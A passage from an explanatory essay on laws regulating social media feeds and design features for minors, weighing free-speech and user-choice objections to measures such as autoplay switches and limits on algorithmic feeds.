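New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, set stricter rules for minors. Each bars platforms from using data about under-18s to select the posts in their feeds, unless a parent consents. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow and search for content. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the California law stand, but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default.

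Courts can also penalise companies after a design has done harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and awarded $6 million, as 张 reports.

### Speech, choice and personalisation

In the US, the main legal objection to these laws is that choosing what to show people is speech. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but left open whether it covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A platform that ranks purely by predicted engagement has a weaker claim to be expressing a view than one that applies its own standards. A law requiring an off switch for autoplay is easier to defend than a ranking rule, since it doesn't affect what anyone may post or what a platform may recommend. A compulsory version of Lee and Sundaram's tax would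 be much harder to defend, because the government would be penalising people for what they said.

Another objection is that governments should not decide how much scrolling is too much. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. It suggests that a good book might count as addictive by the Commission's definition.

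The statement is right that long use doesn't prove harm, but the case for limits doesn't depend on a diagnosis. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment gave up money to keep limits on their own phone use, whereas people rarely pay to limit their novel reading. An off switch leaves the decision to users, as does a feature that is off by default but easy to turn on. The New York and California laws are harder to defend on these grounds because they give the decision to parents.

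People could also lose recommendations they value, as the Netflix simulation suggests. People with unusual tastes have the most to lose, since a list of popular items suits them least. This is a good reason to keep personal recommendations available to adults. It matters little for autoplay or streaks, because a platform can switch those off and still recommend the same videos.
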